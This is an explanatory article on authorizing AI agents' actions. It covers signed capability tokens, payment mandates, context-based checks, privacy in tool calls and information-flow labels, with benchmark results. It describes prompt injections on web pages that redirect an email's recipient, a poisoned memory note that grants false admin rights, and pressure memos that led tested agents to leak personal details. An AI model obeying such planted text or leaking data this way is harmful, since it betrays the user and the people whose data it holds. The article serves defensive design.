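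This criticism seems right, but the alternative is hard to build. Gallo's work is a mathematical theory, and preventing a deputy from misusing its own authority under it requires components that intercept every relevant call and correctly identify what caused it. When a model chooses a call after reading Ana's request, a project plan and a supplier's web page, it may be impossible to tell which of the three caused the call.

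### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Suppose Ana's assistant starts a sub-agent to read the supplier's page. Under OAuth, only the authorization server can issue a narrower token, so the assistant would have to contact it for every sub-agent. A capability token is a capability written as signed data, and some kinds let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Passing on authority equal to or narrower than one's own is called attenuation.

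Macaroons, which date from 2014, support this kind of offline narrowing. They protect their restrictions with hashes that depend on a secret key. Prakash points out that a service needs this key to check a macaroon and could also use it to forge one. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to make one. A holder narrows a Biscuit token by appending a signed block, and the service evaluates the restrictions in all the blocks together. The restrictions are written in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and might require the tool to be "search" or "browse" and the time to be before noon.

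Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, state the attenuation rule exactly. A parent token permits action a on resource r, with a budget of b calls, an expiry time e and a remaining delegation depth d. For the child token, marked with a prime, all five of these conditions must hold:

a′ = a

r′ = r

b′ ≤ b

e′ ≤ e

d′ < d

For example, the assistant may hold a token that allows five page fetches from the supplier's site before 10:30, with a remaining delegation depth of two. It can give the sub-agent a token for two fetches before 10:10, with a depth of one. The sub-agent could pass this on with a depth of zero, and the recipient could not delegate further. The sub-agent could not expand its token to cover other sites or sending mail.

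Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) is a little more flexible because a child agent may receive some of its parent's tools. In one example, a person's system grants the first agent search and email with a budget of $5, and that agent passes on only search with a budget of $1. The final token contains both grants, each signed by whoever made it, so the search service can check the whole chain.

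The rule compares each child with its parent but doesn't add up what several children receive. An agent with a $5 budget could give $5 to each of three sub-agents, and each token would pass. Prakash treats AIP's budgets as a ceiling for each token and leaves total spending to the runtime. It can also be hard to tell whether a grant is narrower. Subramanian and Sengupta note that this depends on the domain. Comparing two expiry times is easy, but a service needs information about how Ana's files are organised to check whether "the supplier folder" lies within "project documents".

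### A token for one email

A token for Ana's message to Ben can combine these ideas. The assistant writes the note first, because the token has to contain a hash of the finished text. The runtime then asks an authorization service, which the model does not control, for this token:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | Ana's assistant, identified by its public key |
| User | Ana |
| Action | Send one message |
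| Recipient | Ben's address, and no other |
| Body | Hash of the exact text of the note |
| Expiry | 10:05, five minutes after issue |
| Use | Once, under a unique identifier |

The authorization service signs the fields together and returns the token. Existing mail services may not understand such a token, in which case a gateway in front of the mail service can do the checking. When the message arrives, the mail service or its gateway proceeds as follows:

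1. It verifies the signature with the authorization service's public key.
2. It has the caller prove that it holds the assistant's private key.
3. It confirms that the token has not expired and that nobody has used its identifier before.
4. It compares the action and the full list of recipients, including hidden copies, with the message in front of it.
5. It computes the hash of the body and compares it with the hash in the token.
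6. It records the identifier as used and sends the message.

If an instruction on the supplier's page leads the assistant to replace Ben with Carla as the recipient, the fourth check fails because the token contains Ben's address. Changing the address in the token would invalidate the signature. The assistant could ask for a new token for Carla, but the authorization service would have to decide whether Ana's request covers sending this text to Carla.

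Changing a sentence makes the hash check fail, but so does a harmless change such as different line endings, so every party has to convert the text into bytes in the same way before hashing it. The hash also has to cover the subject line and attachments, or an attacker could change those instead. If somebody copies the token, its expiry and single-use restriction limit how long the copy remains usable.

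### Binding an approval to a payment

Payments need the same precision. One way to provide it is a signed mandate, an instruction signed by or for the payer that limits what an agent may buy. Prakash lists Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a 2025 proposal for a cryptographic record of transactions that agents initiate. Subramanian and Sengupta give the example of a two-stage mandate for a trip to Paris. The traveller signs a token that gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000. The coordinator passes $1,500 of it to a flight agent, which may reserve seats but not pay for them. Once the traveller accepts the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that permit payment of more precise amounts.

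Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, tie the approval to one exact payment. They are executives at ChainIT, and their white paper describes the company's own protocol. Its main steps are these:

1. Software writes the proposed payment in a fixed format and computes a hash of it, which they call the transaction digest: digest = Hash(payer | payee | destination | amount | currency | fees | expiry | …).
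2. A policy engine checks the payment and reserves the amount against the payer's limit, so that two simultaneous requests cannot spend the same allowance.
3. If the policy requires a person's approval, that person sees the details and approves this digest.
4. The system issues a single-use credential that contains the digest.
5. An adapter in front of the payment system computes the digest again from the instruction it is about to submit. If the two match, it uses up the credential and submits the payment.

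The same checks apply when people make payments without an agent. Somebody may change the beneficiary's account after a finance director approves an invoice, or the director may approve a screen that doesn't match the file the bank later receives. In both cases the digest would differ and the payment would stop. Blackburn and colleagues also require the approver to have independent authority over the payment, because an approval cannot supply missing authority. The credential's signature and expiry time don't show whether someone has since withdrawn the underlying authority, so the protocol checks that separately.

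A person can't tell what a hash represents by looking at it, so Ana has to trust the screen that displays the payment details. If a compromised agent controls that screen, it could show her one payment and ask her to approve the hash of another. It might also click the approval button itself. For higher-risk requests, Vuppala therefore recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check.

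Single use makes it harder to recover from a lost reply. If the connection fails just after submission, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Blackburn and colleagues require the adapter to find out before it submits anything new. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Ana's mail service would need a similar safeguard, or Ben might receive the note twice or not at all.

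### Costs and attack tests

These checks added very little time when Prakash measured AIP on one laptop. A token for a single step was 356 bytes, and verifying it took an average of 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each further delegation added about 340 to 380 bytes. After five delegations, the token was under 2.5 kilobytes and verification took less than a millisecond in either language. In ten runs with two agents and a live language model, AIP accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. These tests used connections within one machine, so they do not include the time needed to contact another server to look up a key or check for revocation.

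Prakash also ran six kinds of attack on AIP, 100 times each: using a tool outside the grant, delegating too many times, presenting an expired token, checking a token against the wrong key, altering a token, and delegating without stating a purpose. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but they have no rule limiting delegation depth or requiring a purpose.

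The 600 attempts are less impressive than they sound because signature and expiry checks give the same answer each time, so a hundred repetitions show little more than one. The rule about purposes rejects an empty field, but an agent could fill it with any word. The tests do show that the software enforces its stated rules. Prakash says clearly that AIP doesn't prevent an agent from misusing permitted tools, and that someone who copies a token may be able to reuse it before it expires.

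AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, had a harder test because a language model was choosing the calls. Before each call, the agent asks a policy engine for a token and gives a purpose. The engine issues one only if seven conditions hold:

- The system has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source.
- The policy allows the stated purpose.
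- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds the tokens that the policy requires first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from the session.

A gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool. The condition on sources would help against a changed recipient, because the engine refuses a payment if the payee's name appears only in untrusted text. It accepts a name that also appears in the user's request. An agent's trust score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each anomaly. By default, the agent loses write permission after two anomalies and all permissions after three.

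Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the system on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark that plants instructions in tool results. The last column shows the drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
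| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the reduction in attacks is large. The reduction probably comes more from the conditions for issuing a token than from the token itself. In these benchmarks, the same system issues the token and checks it moments later, so an attacker has little chance to steal or forge it. Signatures matter more when authority passes between agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested delegation separately, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in another session.

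Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies themselves, using the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, and left them unchanged during the tests. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 78.35% of AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent, but Progent had to generate its policies from each request. A company would have to write rules for tasks it hadn't seen. Even careful authors make mistakes. AgentCap's policy checker found two conflicting rules in one customer-service policy that made a tool impossible for any agent to use.

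Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used an argument that the policy did not protect or a data source that it had not labelled. In others, the attacker only wanted the agent to write a particular text in its answer, which requires no harmful tool call, so a gateway that checks tool calls cannot stop it.

### A valid token for the wrong note

Suppose an overly broad grant lets the assistant read the salary file, and its draft to Ben explains that the project is over budget because one engineer earns more than planned. The runtime requests a token for this draft. The token has the correct agent, user and recipient, and its hash matches because the authorization service computed it from the same text. Every check by the mail service passes, so it sends the salary information to Ben.

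The proof also doesn't show that Ana meant to send this message. She asked for a status note, and some component had to decide that this message was one. In AgentCap, the model supplies the stated purpose, so a misled assistant can label a harmful message as an ordinary project update. Ana's approval would be better evidence, provided that she read the draft and recognised where the sentence about the engineer came from. The mail service cannot determine the sentence's origin from the token, which contains a fingerprint of the text but no record of its source files.

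## Checking each action against its context

An agent can hold a valid token and still take an improper action, because the token omits many of the facts that make an action proper. Suppose a company's agent has credentials that let it query the personnel database for every employee's salary. The database would receive the same query no matter who asked the agent for help or what they asked for. The agent should run the query if the head of payroll needs the salaries for the annual pay review. It should refuse if the request comes from an engineer who has no access to the database, even though its own credentials would work. It also shouldn't fetch salaries if the head of payroll asked only for a list of birthdays.

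*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) uses a similar salary request as an example of a confused deputy. It argues that whether an action is secure depends on its context, so the action can't be judged by inspecting it alone. A filter that treats every instruction to delete a file the same way will either block ordinary cleanup or permit sabotage.

### The execution context

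Siu and colleagues call the relevant facts the execution context. At step t of a task, it is

Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, Sₜ, G)

For Ana's note, the six parts are:

- p, the user's request: Ana's sentence asking for a status note to Ben and Carla.
- Trₜ₋₁, the trajectory: every tool call so far and what each one returned.
- Mₜ, the memory that lasts from one task to the next, such as Ana's preference for short notes.
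- Eₜ, the state of outside systems, for instance whether the note is still a draft.
- Sₜ, the authenticated sources at this step: Ana and the system's own processes, but not the supplier's web page.
- G, a graph of permissions, which records who or what may access or influence what.

The execution context changes with every tool call, so Siu and colleagues require a fresh check at each step. The line "phase two will start in May" may be harmless in a message to Carla if the assistant took the date from the project plan, but a leak if it took the date from the budget. Because the text is the same in both cases, a check can distinguish them only by examining the trajectory.

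### Four properties of a secure action

In this framework, an action is secure only if it has four properties.

Task alignment means that the agent is allowed to pursue the user's objective and that its work as a whole still serves that objective. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that should order ingredients but starts shopping for a skillet because the recipe recommends one. Ana's assistant would stray from its task in the same way if it found a delayed milestone and began negotiating a new delivery date with Carla.

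Action alignment requires that the user's request call for each action the agent takes. A cooking assistant that looks up its user's medical records to suggest a recipe is still working on recipes, but the request did not call for those records. If an agent is asked to write a status note, opening the salary file fails this test, while opening the budget is a less clear case.

Source authorization means the agent takes instructions only from authenticated sources. In one example, an assistant violates this by obeying the text "use payment method ending in 9876" on a recipe page. The supplier's page could similarly contain an instruction for Ana's assistant to copy the note to a second address at the supplier's firm.

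Data isolation means that everyone who receives information through a tool call is allowed to see it. A customer service agent violates this rule by telling one customer another customer's balance. Ana's assistant may send a sentence based on the budget to Ben but not to Carla, so an email to both must leave that sentence out.

Siu and colleagues combine the properties in one definition. An action aₜ is secure in Cₜ exactly when all of these hold:

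- Task alignment: o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1
- Action alignment: Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1
- Source authorization: for every source s of an instruction behind the action, s ∈ Sₜ or Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1
- Data isolation: for every source s of the data and every recipient r, (s, r) ∈ R

Here o₀ is the objective of the request, O is the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and R is the set of permitted flows in the graph G. The function H_Tr returns 1 if the trajectory serves the objective, and Hₐ returns 1 if the action does. Each returns 0 otherwise.

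The "or" under source authorization lets an agent obey "bake at 350°F" when somebody has told it to follow a recipe, although the recipe page is not an authenticated source. But as written, it also makes source authorization redundant, because action alignment already requires Hₐ to equal 1, and whenever it does, the source authorization condition is true for any source. The definition would therefore allow the payment card example, which Siu and colleagues present as a violation even though the payment serves the task. A stricter rule could let the supplier's page provide facts for the note while leaving the choice of recipients to Ana. AgentCap already checks payees in roughly this way.

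It is also unclear how to compute several of these terms. Siu and colleagues call them oracle functions, which specify what a perfect check would need to know, whether or not anyone can build one. Source authorization, for example, depends on finding out which text caused a call. Gallo's theory has the same difficulty, which is an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An agent could report which instruction it followed, but it might have made up that explanation afterwards.

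Some evidence suggests that even an imperfect check of whether an action fits the task is worth attempting. Siu and colleagues cite earlier results on AgentDojo, where removing tools the task did not need cut successful attacks by 88%, while marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's request cut them by at most 28%. They also attribute an injection detector's 86% reduction in attacks to the same kind of check. This is doubtful, because the detector examines incoming text instead of actions. The detector also reduced task completion from 69.0% to 41.5%.

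The four properties come from a review of 87 papers, in which every documented attack violated at least one of them. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the four are sufficient. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later make everything in the folder readable to all users. Each step could serve the task, but together they expose the file. The framework also assumes one agent working for one user, so it does not specify how to pass the execution context to a sub-agent.

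### Contextual integrity

Siu and colleagues define data isolation only in terms of where data comes from and where it goes. Contextual integrity is a broader theory, which holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information is appropriate to its setting. It describes a flow by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which the sender may pass it on. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) sets out a framework for the theory.

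In the sentence about an engineer's pay causing the overspend, the sender is Ana, acting through her assistant, and the recipient is Ben. The engineer is the subject, and the type of information is a salary. The condition might be that Ana uses salary figures only to manage the project's costs and tells nobody else. Changing one of these five elements can change whether the disclosure is appropriate. If the salary were Ben's own, telling him would probably be fine, even though the sender, recipient and type of information would be the same. A rule that only bars Ben from the salary file cannot distinguish between these cases.

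The purpose of a transfer matters too. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, note that a postal address is appropriate in a delivery order but not in a request for product support, even if one company handles both. They turn this into a test for each value in a tool call. A violation occurs when

d is in the context window, d appears in field f of the call, and allow(s, d, p, r, f) is false

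where d is the value, s is its source, p is the purpose of the call, and r is the recipient. A trusted policy defines "allow". Permission to read the value or to use the tool does not settle the question.

### What agents disclose in tool calls

Many tools make over-disclosure easy because they accept almost any text. Shayesteh and Wilson examined 2,344 tool specifications written for OpenAI's custom GPTs and found that 36.9% had at least one loosely defined free-text field, such as "notes" or "context" (cited in Fu and Fu, 2026, *ArguShield*). An agent can put a passport number in such a field and still produce a valid call.

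Dong and colleagues measured how often agents do this under pressure. Each of their 120 sessions contained an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The agent had to draft neutral background for a product offer and return it as the arguments of a tool call, the kind of call that could go to a third-party skill, an add-on that gives an agent new instructions or tools. Dong and colleagues varied two things:

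- Pressure. At the lowest of six levels, the tool merely had empty fields for the personal details. Higher levels added a memo that asked for the details, then called them essential for the launch, and finally invoked a compliance manager's authority to override other instructions.
- Privacy policy. At the lowest of four levels, the agent saw no rule about the details. The strictest policy prohibited them for this purpose and recipient and stated that it took precedence over any memo.

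Five models each went through all 24 combinations once. A session counted as a disclosure if the call contained at least one of the four details word for word.

| Privacy policy the agent saw | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 66.7% |
| Minimise personal data | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four details | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 | 46.7% |
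| Prohibited for this purpose, whatever a memo says | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 | 26.7% |

The overall disclosure rate fell as the policy became stricter, but the whole decline came from the DeepSeek models. The Claude models disclosed details about as often under the strictest policy as with no policy. A company that tested its privacy instructions on one model and then switched to another could lose the protection without noticing. When agents disclosed any details, they disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four.

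The disclosure rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate was low partly because ten of its 24 responses contained no readable arguments and were counted as sessions without a disclosure. It disclosed details in five of the other 14, or 36%.

Reading the agent's explanation would not have reliably caught these disclosures. The DeepSeek models sent personal details in 26 sessions, and the response never used the language of making an exception to a rule. Dong and colleagues also tested whether two of the models let a person's income influence the offer without copying the figure. They found no sign of this in 60 calls, though they tested only a few output fields.

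Every session used the same task, and each combination of model, pressure and policy had only one trial. The people were fictional, and the researchers captured the calls on their own machine, so no outside service received anything. The rates show that a written policy can fail under pressure, but not how often this happens in ordinary office work.

Fu and Fu found a similar problem without an attacker. They gave four other models 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, such as booking a hotel for someone whose profile also contained a passport number and a home address. Agents released information they should have withheld or asked about at a rate of 84% on standard tasks and 76% on tasks with stricter limits. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to between 0% and 8%, depending on the model and the tasks. But it also made the agents withhold details the tools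 needed, and on average they completed 75% of the standard tasks and 69% of the stricter ones.

ArguShield, Fu and Fu's own system, checks the finished call instead. For each value, it checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should have it. It then keeps the value, removes it, or holds it until the user confirms. Unauthorized releases fell to 9% and 6%, while agents completed 97% of tasks when a simulated user approved every confirmation request. Removing the recipient check increased unauthorized releases more than removing either of the other two checks.

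These results probably overstate how well ArguShield would do for Ana. It uses the benchmark's success criteria to decide whether a task needs a value, and nobody has written such criteria for her note. On standard tasks, it also still released apparently minor information, such as preferences and scheduling details, at a rate of 55%, compared with 2% for medical, financial and other highly sensitive data. A status note consists largely of such minor information, and revealing some of it could be costly in a negotiation with a supplier.

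### Six places for an enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point, from beside the model to inside the service that holds the data.

| Place | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and the proposed arguments | Calls that pass through it |
| In the agent's runtime | The task, the steps so far and any sub-agents | Any step the runtime handles |
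| Around a single tool | That tool's arguments | A wrong recipient, file or amount, but not hidden side effects |
| At a gateway to the tools | The object, the operation and the contents of the token | Calls that break the rules for a resource or token |
| In a sandbox or the operating system | Files, network connections and running programs | Forbidden access to the machine, but not misuse of a permitted application |
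| Inside the service | The account, the resource and the operation | The operation itself |

Surapani and colleagues find that an enforcement point close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision. Ana's runtime has her request and a record of the files the assistant has opened, so it could detect that the assistant read the budget just before writing to Carla. But if the assistant can also send mail through a command line that the runtime does not monitor, a message sent that way bypasses the check. The mail service handles every message from Ana's account, however the assistant sends it, so it can block any of them, but it has little basis for blocking one that is properly addressed.

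When the check is separate from the action, conditions can also change between the two. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent verifies who owns a file, but somebody replaces the file before the agent uses it. A check inside the file store could examine the file at the moment of use.

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several enforcement points. For Ana, the runtime could remove tools that a status note doesn't need. A wrapper around the mail tool could compare the recipients with her request, and the mail service could confirm that the account may send the message. None of these would catch a budget figure in the message body unless some component reported that the assistant had read the budget. A token can carry that information to the mail service, but only after it has been established.

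Commercial platforms have the same gap. Surapani and colleagues report that the permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can limit which tools or services an agent reaches. But the service that receives the call still has no information about which task justified it.

### Who supplies the facts

A policy might allow a message to Carla if its purpose is "project update" and it contains no financial data. If the assistant fills in both fields itself, as AgentCap's model does with the purpose, the policy relies on the assistant's own description of the message it is checking. Even an honest assistant could get the fields wrong if it didn't recognise where a sentence came from. Surapani and colleagues raise this problem for attribute-based access control. When the runtime can't reliably supply the purpose of a call or the sensitivity of its data, the system either refuses too much or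 relies on attributes "produced by the very model it governs".

Dong and colleagues propose taking these facts from records that the model cannot change. The tool's registration lists where its data goes and which fields it may receive. The active task provides the purpose, and each item in the context window has a record of its source and permitted uses. Their monitor ignores claims about authority in the model's text, retrieved documents, skills and proposed tool arguments. For Ana's note, the purpose would come from the request she typed, the recipients from the message's address fields, and the list of files from the runtime's log.

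An agent's memory is not a safe place to store permissions. Siu and colleagues describe a malicious document that causes an agent to save a false note that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights to all databases. When Alice later asks for data, the agent treats the note as true. An enforcement point that checked the company's permission system would find that she has no such rights.

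Dong and colleagues have barely tested their monitor. In 12 existing sessions, it blocked all 12 calls that copied a prohibited profile. In a second check, where some calls were allowed to include the person's occupation, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorized ones. Both checks used prepared calls and complete records of where each value came from. The monitor detects exact copies and a few conversions registered in advance, such as an income of $175,000 becoming a "premium" offer, but it would miss a paraphrase of the budget such as "money is short".

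Even with trustworthy records, checking an action requires judgement. The runtime can prove that Ana asked for "a status note", but a person or another model has to decide what belongs in one. Automatic reviewers can make some of these decisions, but they also make errors.

### Training authorization into the model

Since the model already sees the request and the data, it might learn to make the decision itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained three small open-weight models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, to check permissions before every answer or tool call. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the user cannot edit, lists the permissions of the user and those that each tool requires. Retrieved documents carry permission labels as well. The model then writes out three steps:

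1. It states which permissions the request, the documents and the tool require.
2. It states which permissions the user has.
3. It compares the two and decides whether to continue or refuse.

The rule it learns is

C_req ⊆ C_u

which means that the user must have every permission the task requires. The training examples covered users with all the necessary permissions, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none.

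When the user had the right permissions, the models chose correct phone actions in 94.5% to 96.1% of test cases, within one percentage point of the same models' accuracy after ordinary training on the task. But the Mistral model's score on one set of general knowledge questions fell by about ten points. When users lacked permission, the models refused nearly 100% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested eight kinds of persuasion and jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model break its rules. These succeeded at most 0.27% of the time against the two larger models. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed in up to 9.12% of cases under attack when the user was a member of the public, though it already failed in 6.54% of cases without any attack.

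These attacks were all in the user's own prompt and were meant to get answers to questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. Li and colleagues did not report testing attacks placed in a web page or another tool result to make the agent misuse a tool, which is the danger with the supplier's page.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a false statement into one of the written steps, such as a claim that the permissions did not match. Whichever step they changed, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, which shows that the steps affect the outcome. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that authorization has become part of the model's reasoning. But it also means that inserted text can override correct permissions in the system prompt. The experiment reported only a change towards refusal, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could insert a false approval as successfully.

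Training has a clear advantage in protecting knowledge stored in the model itself, because users can reach that knowledge without going through a file or database where an ordinary access check could stop them. A well-trained model would also propose fewer improper tool calls. Surapani and colleagues value training for this reason, but only as a first filter. They want code outside the model to make the final decision because a trained model complies only with some probability and leaves no dependable record of why it allowed a call. Training also rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and models can learn to satisfy the stand-in without doing what the designers intended.

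When files and tools have known labels, there is a strong case for checking permissions with code outside the model. Comparing two sets of permissions takes a few lines of code and gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the prompt. Li and colleagues compared their method with an external check, but that check used another trained model to guess which permission a question required. We can infer little from that comparison about a program that can read the label on Ana's salary file.

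Neither approach would protect Ana's note if it used this rule unchanged. Ana is the user and has permission to read everything, so the rule would allow even a message that quoted the budget to Carla. The check has to use Carla's permissions instead, and it needs a label for a sentence the assistant has just written. That label can come from the labels on Ana's files only if some component tracks which files went into the sentence.

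## Tracking sensitive data through an agent

Once Ana's assistant has read the plan and the budget, any sentence it writes may draw on either file, and the wording won't always show which. Information-flow control deals with this by labeling data when it enters the system and computing a new label whenever a program combines data. An enforcement point can then compare a note's label with its list of recipients.

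### Labels and the join

A label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether the system trusts the source. Ana's project plan is trusted and open to Ana, Ben and Carla, while the supplier's web page is untrusted and open to everyone.

If a text draws on two sources, only people who may read both should read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, express this as an intersection of the two sets of readers. For the plan and the budget it gives

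{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

The assistant may therefore send Ben, but not Carla, a note that draws on both files. Similarly, a text is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

This rule for combining labels is called the join. Costa and colleagues require the labels to form a lattice, a structure familiar in computer security since Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In a lattice, some labels are stricter than others, and any two labels have a join, the mildest label at least as strict as both. The label {Ana} would also be safe for the plan and the budget together, but it would needlessly shut out Ben. Sometimes neither of two labels is stricter than the other, as with {Ana, Ben} and {Ana, Carla}, whose join is {Ana}. Data may move only to a label at least as strict as its current one.

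The order of the sources does not affect the result, so the runtime can update one label for the whole context window after each tool call. The table shows how the label changes as the assistant opens Ana's four sources.

| Source the assistant opens | Trust in the context window afterwards | Who may read a text written from it |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | Trusted | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| Budget | Trusted | Ana and Ben |
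| Supplier's web page | Untrusted | Ana and Ben |
| Salary file | Untrusted | Ana |

### Over-restriction

After the last step, the runtime has to treat anything the model writes as possibly containing salary information. It therefore blocks even a note to Ben or Carla that draws only on the plan. An intersection can remove readers but never add them, so the restriction lasts until someone clears the context window or makes an exception. This over-restriction is called label creep. It also affects trust, because a single web page makes everything the assistant does afterwards untrusted.

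A more precise label would require knowing which inputs influenced a particular sentence of the output. An analyst can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but nobody can yet do this exactly for a language model, because it mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating those inputs as an open research challenge.

Costa and colleagues describe a partial solution by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024). The method looks for a smaller set of inputs from which the model would give a comparable answer, then has the model write the answer again from those inputs alone. If the salary file is not among them, the new answer can't quote it, even if the file influenced the first answer. It is simpler to deny the assistant access to the salary file for this task, which is another argument for narrow grants.

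### Channels whose members have different permissions

Many agents post in group chats as well as sending email. Write S for the people who may read a text and R for the people who can read the channel. The agent may post only if

R ⊆ S

so that every member of the channel is a permitted reader. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a project channel, and Ben asks the assistant there why a milestone is late. The answer draws on the budget, so S is {Ana, Ben}, but R also includes Carla. The runtime must refuse the post even though Ben, who asked, may read every word of it. The assistant can answer from the plan in the channel and send Ben the rest in a direct message.

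The same rule is very restrictive in large channels. In a channel of forty people, an agent can use only material that all forty may read, and adding one contractor can reduce what it may say to the other thirty-nine. Membership also changes after the check. If Carla joins a channel in June and can scroll back to May, she can read a budget message that was permissible when the assistant posted it. A system would have to hide the older messages from her or check their labels before admitting her.

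### How FIDES keeps data out of the context window

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces over-restriction by keeping restricted data away from the model that plans the work. For Ana's note, the full design would work like this:

1. The runtime labels Ana's request trusted and public, which is the default for what a user types. The context window starts with that label.
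2. The assistant asks for the plan. The file tool returns the text with its label, {Ana, Ben, Carla}. This is stricter than the label of the context window, so the runtime stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The budget goes into a second variable, which only Ana and Ben may read. The context window keeps its original label.
4. The assistant asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to write a note from the plan. The runtime stores the note in a new variable that Ana, Ben and Carla may read. A second note, from the plan and the budget together, gets the label {Ana, Ben}.
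5. The assistant calls the mail tool twice, naming Carla and the first note, then Ben and the second. The runtime replaces each variable name with its text, checks the call against policy and sends the message.

Opening the salary file would no longer affect the other notes, because its text would be stored in a separate variable. If the assistant confused the two notes and addressed the second one to Carla, the runtime could block it based on the label alone.

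The checks in step 5 follow two policies. The first requires a trusted label on any call that changes or sends something, so that no untrusted text has influenced the decision to make the call. The second is the rule R ⊆ S for permitted flows. Both are needed. With only the rule on flows, an instruction on the supplier's page could still make the assistant send Ben a misleading message, as long as Ben may read the contents. The first policy can also be more selective. For example, it might prevent untrusted text from influencing the choice of tool and recipient but let the body of a message quote a web search.

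Sometimes the assistant has to see hidden data to decide what to do next. For example, Ana's assistant might need to open the budget only if a milestone is late. FIDES lets the assistant ask the isolated model a question and restrict the answer's type, for instance to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. The runtime then reveals only that answer. A yes or no is too short to contain an injected instruction. FIDES records the answer's type in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text.

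Accepting such an answer is a deliberate exception to the join. Declassification lets more people read data than its label allows, and endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted. A user can do either by approving a message or a source, but a restricted type lets a policy allow some cases in advance. One answer reveals little, but twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one number among about a million, so a policy that declassified every yes or no about the salary file could give away a salary. The isolated model can also answer wrongly. Text on the supplier's page might cause it to report that delivery is on schedule when it is not, and the assistant would pass the error on.

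### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, using attacks that assume the adversary knows which tools the agent has. They compared it with a basic planner, an agent whose model reads every tool result. With GPT-4o as the model and the policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 20 successful attacks against the basic planner and 3 against FIDES. Costa and colleagues read those cases and concluded that none had succeeded, because either the agent had done nothing harmful or the policy had stopped the call.

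So the checks alone stopped the attacks, and hiding data affected how much work an agent could do under them. The table shows tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack).

| Model | Basic planner, checks off | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
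| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the checks enforced, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. With the checks off, the extra machinery lowered the completion rate by 6.3 points with o1, the figure Costa and colleagues give, and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or forgot to use the isolated model. A company that moved from an unprotected agent to FIDES with checks would lose about 23 points even with o1. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may lose less.

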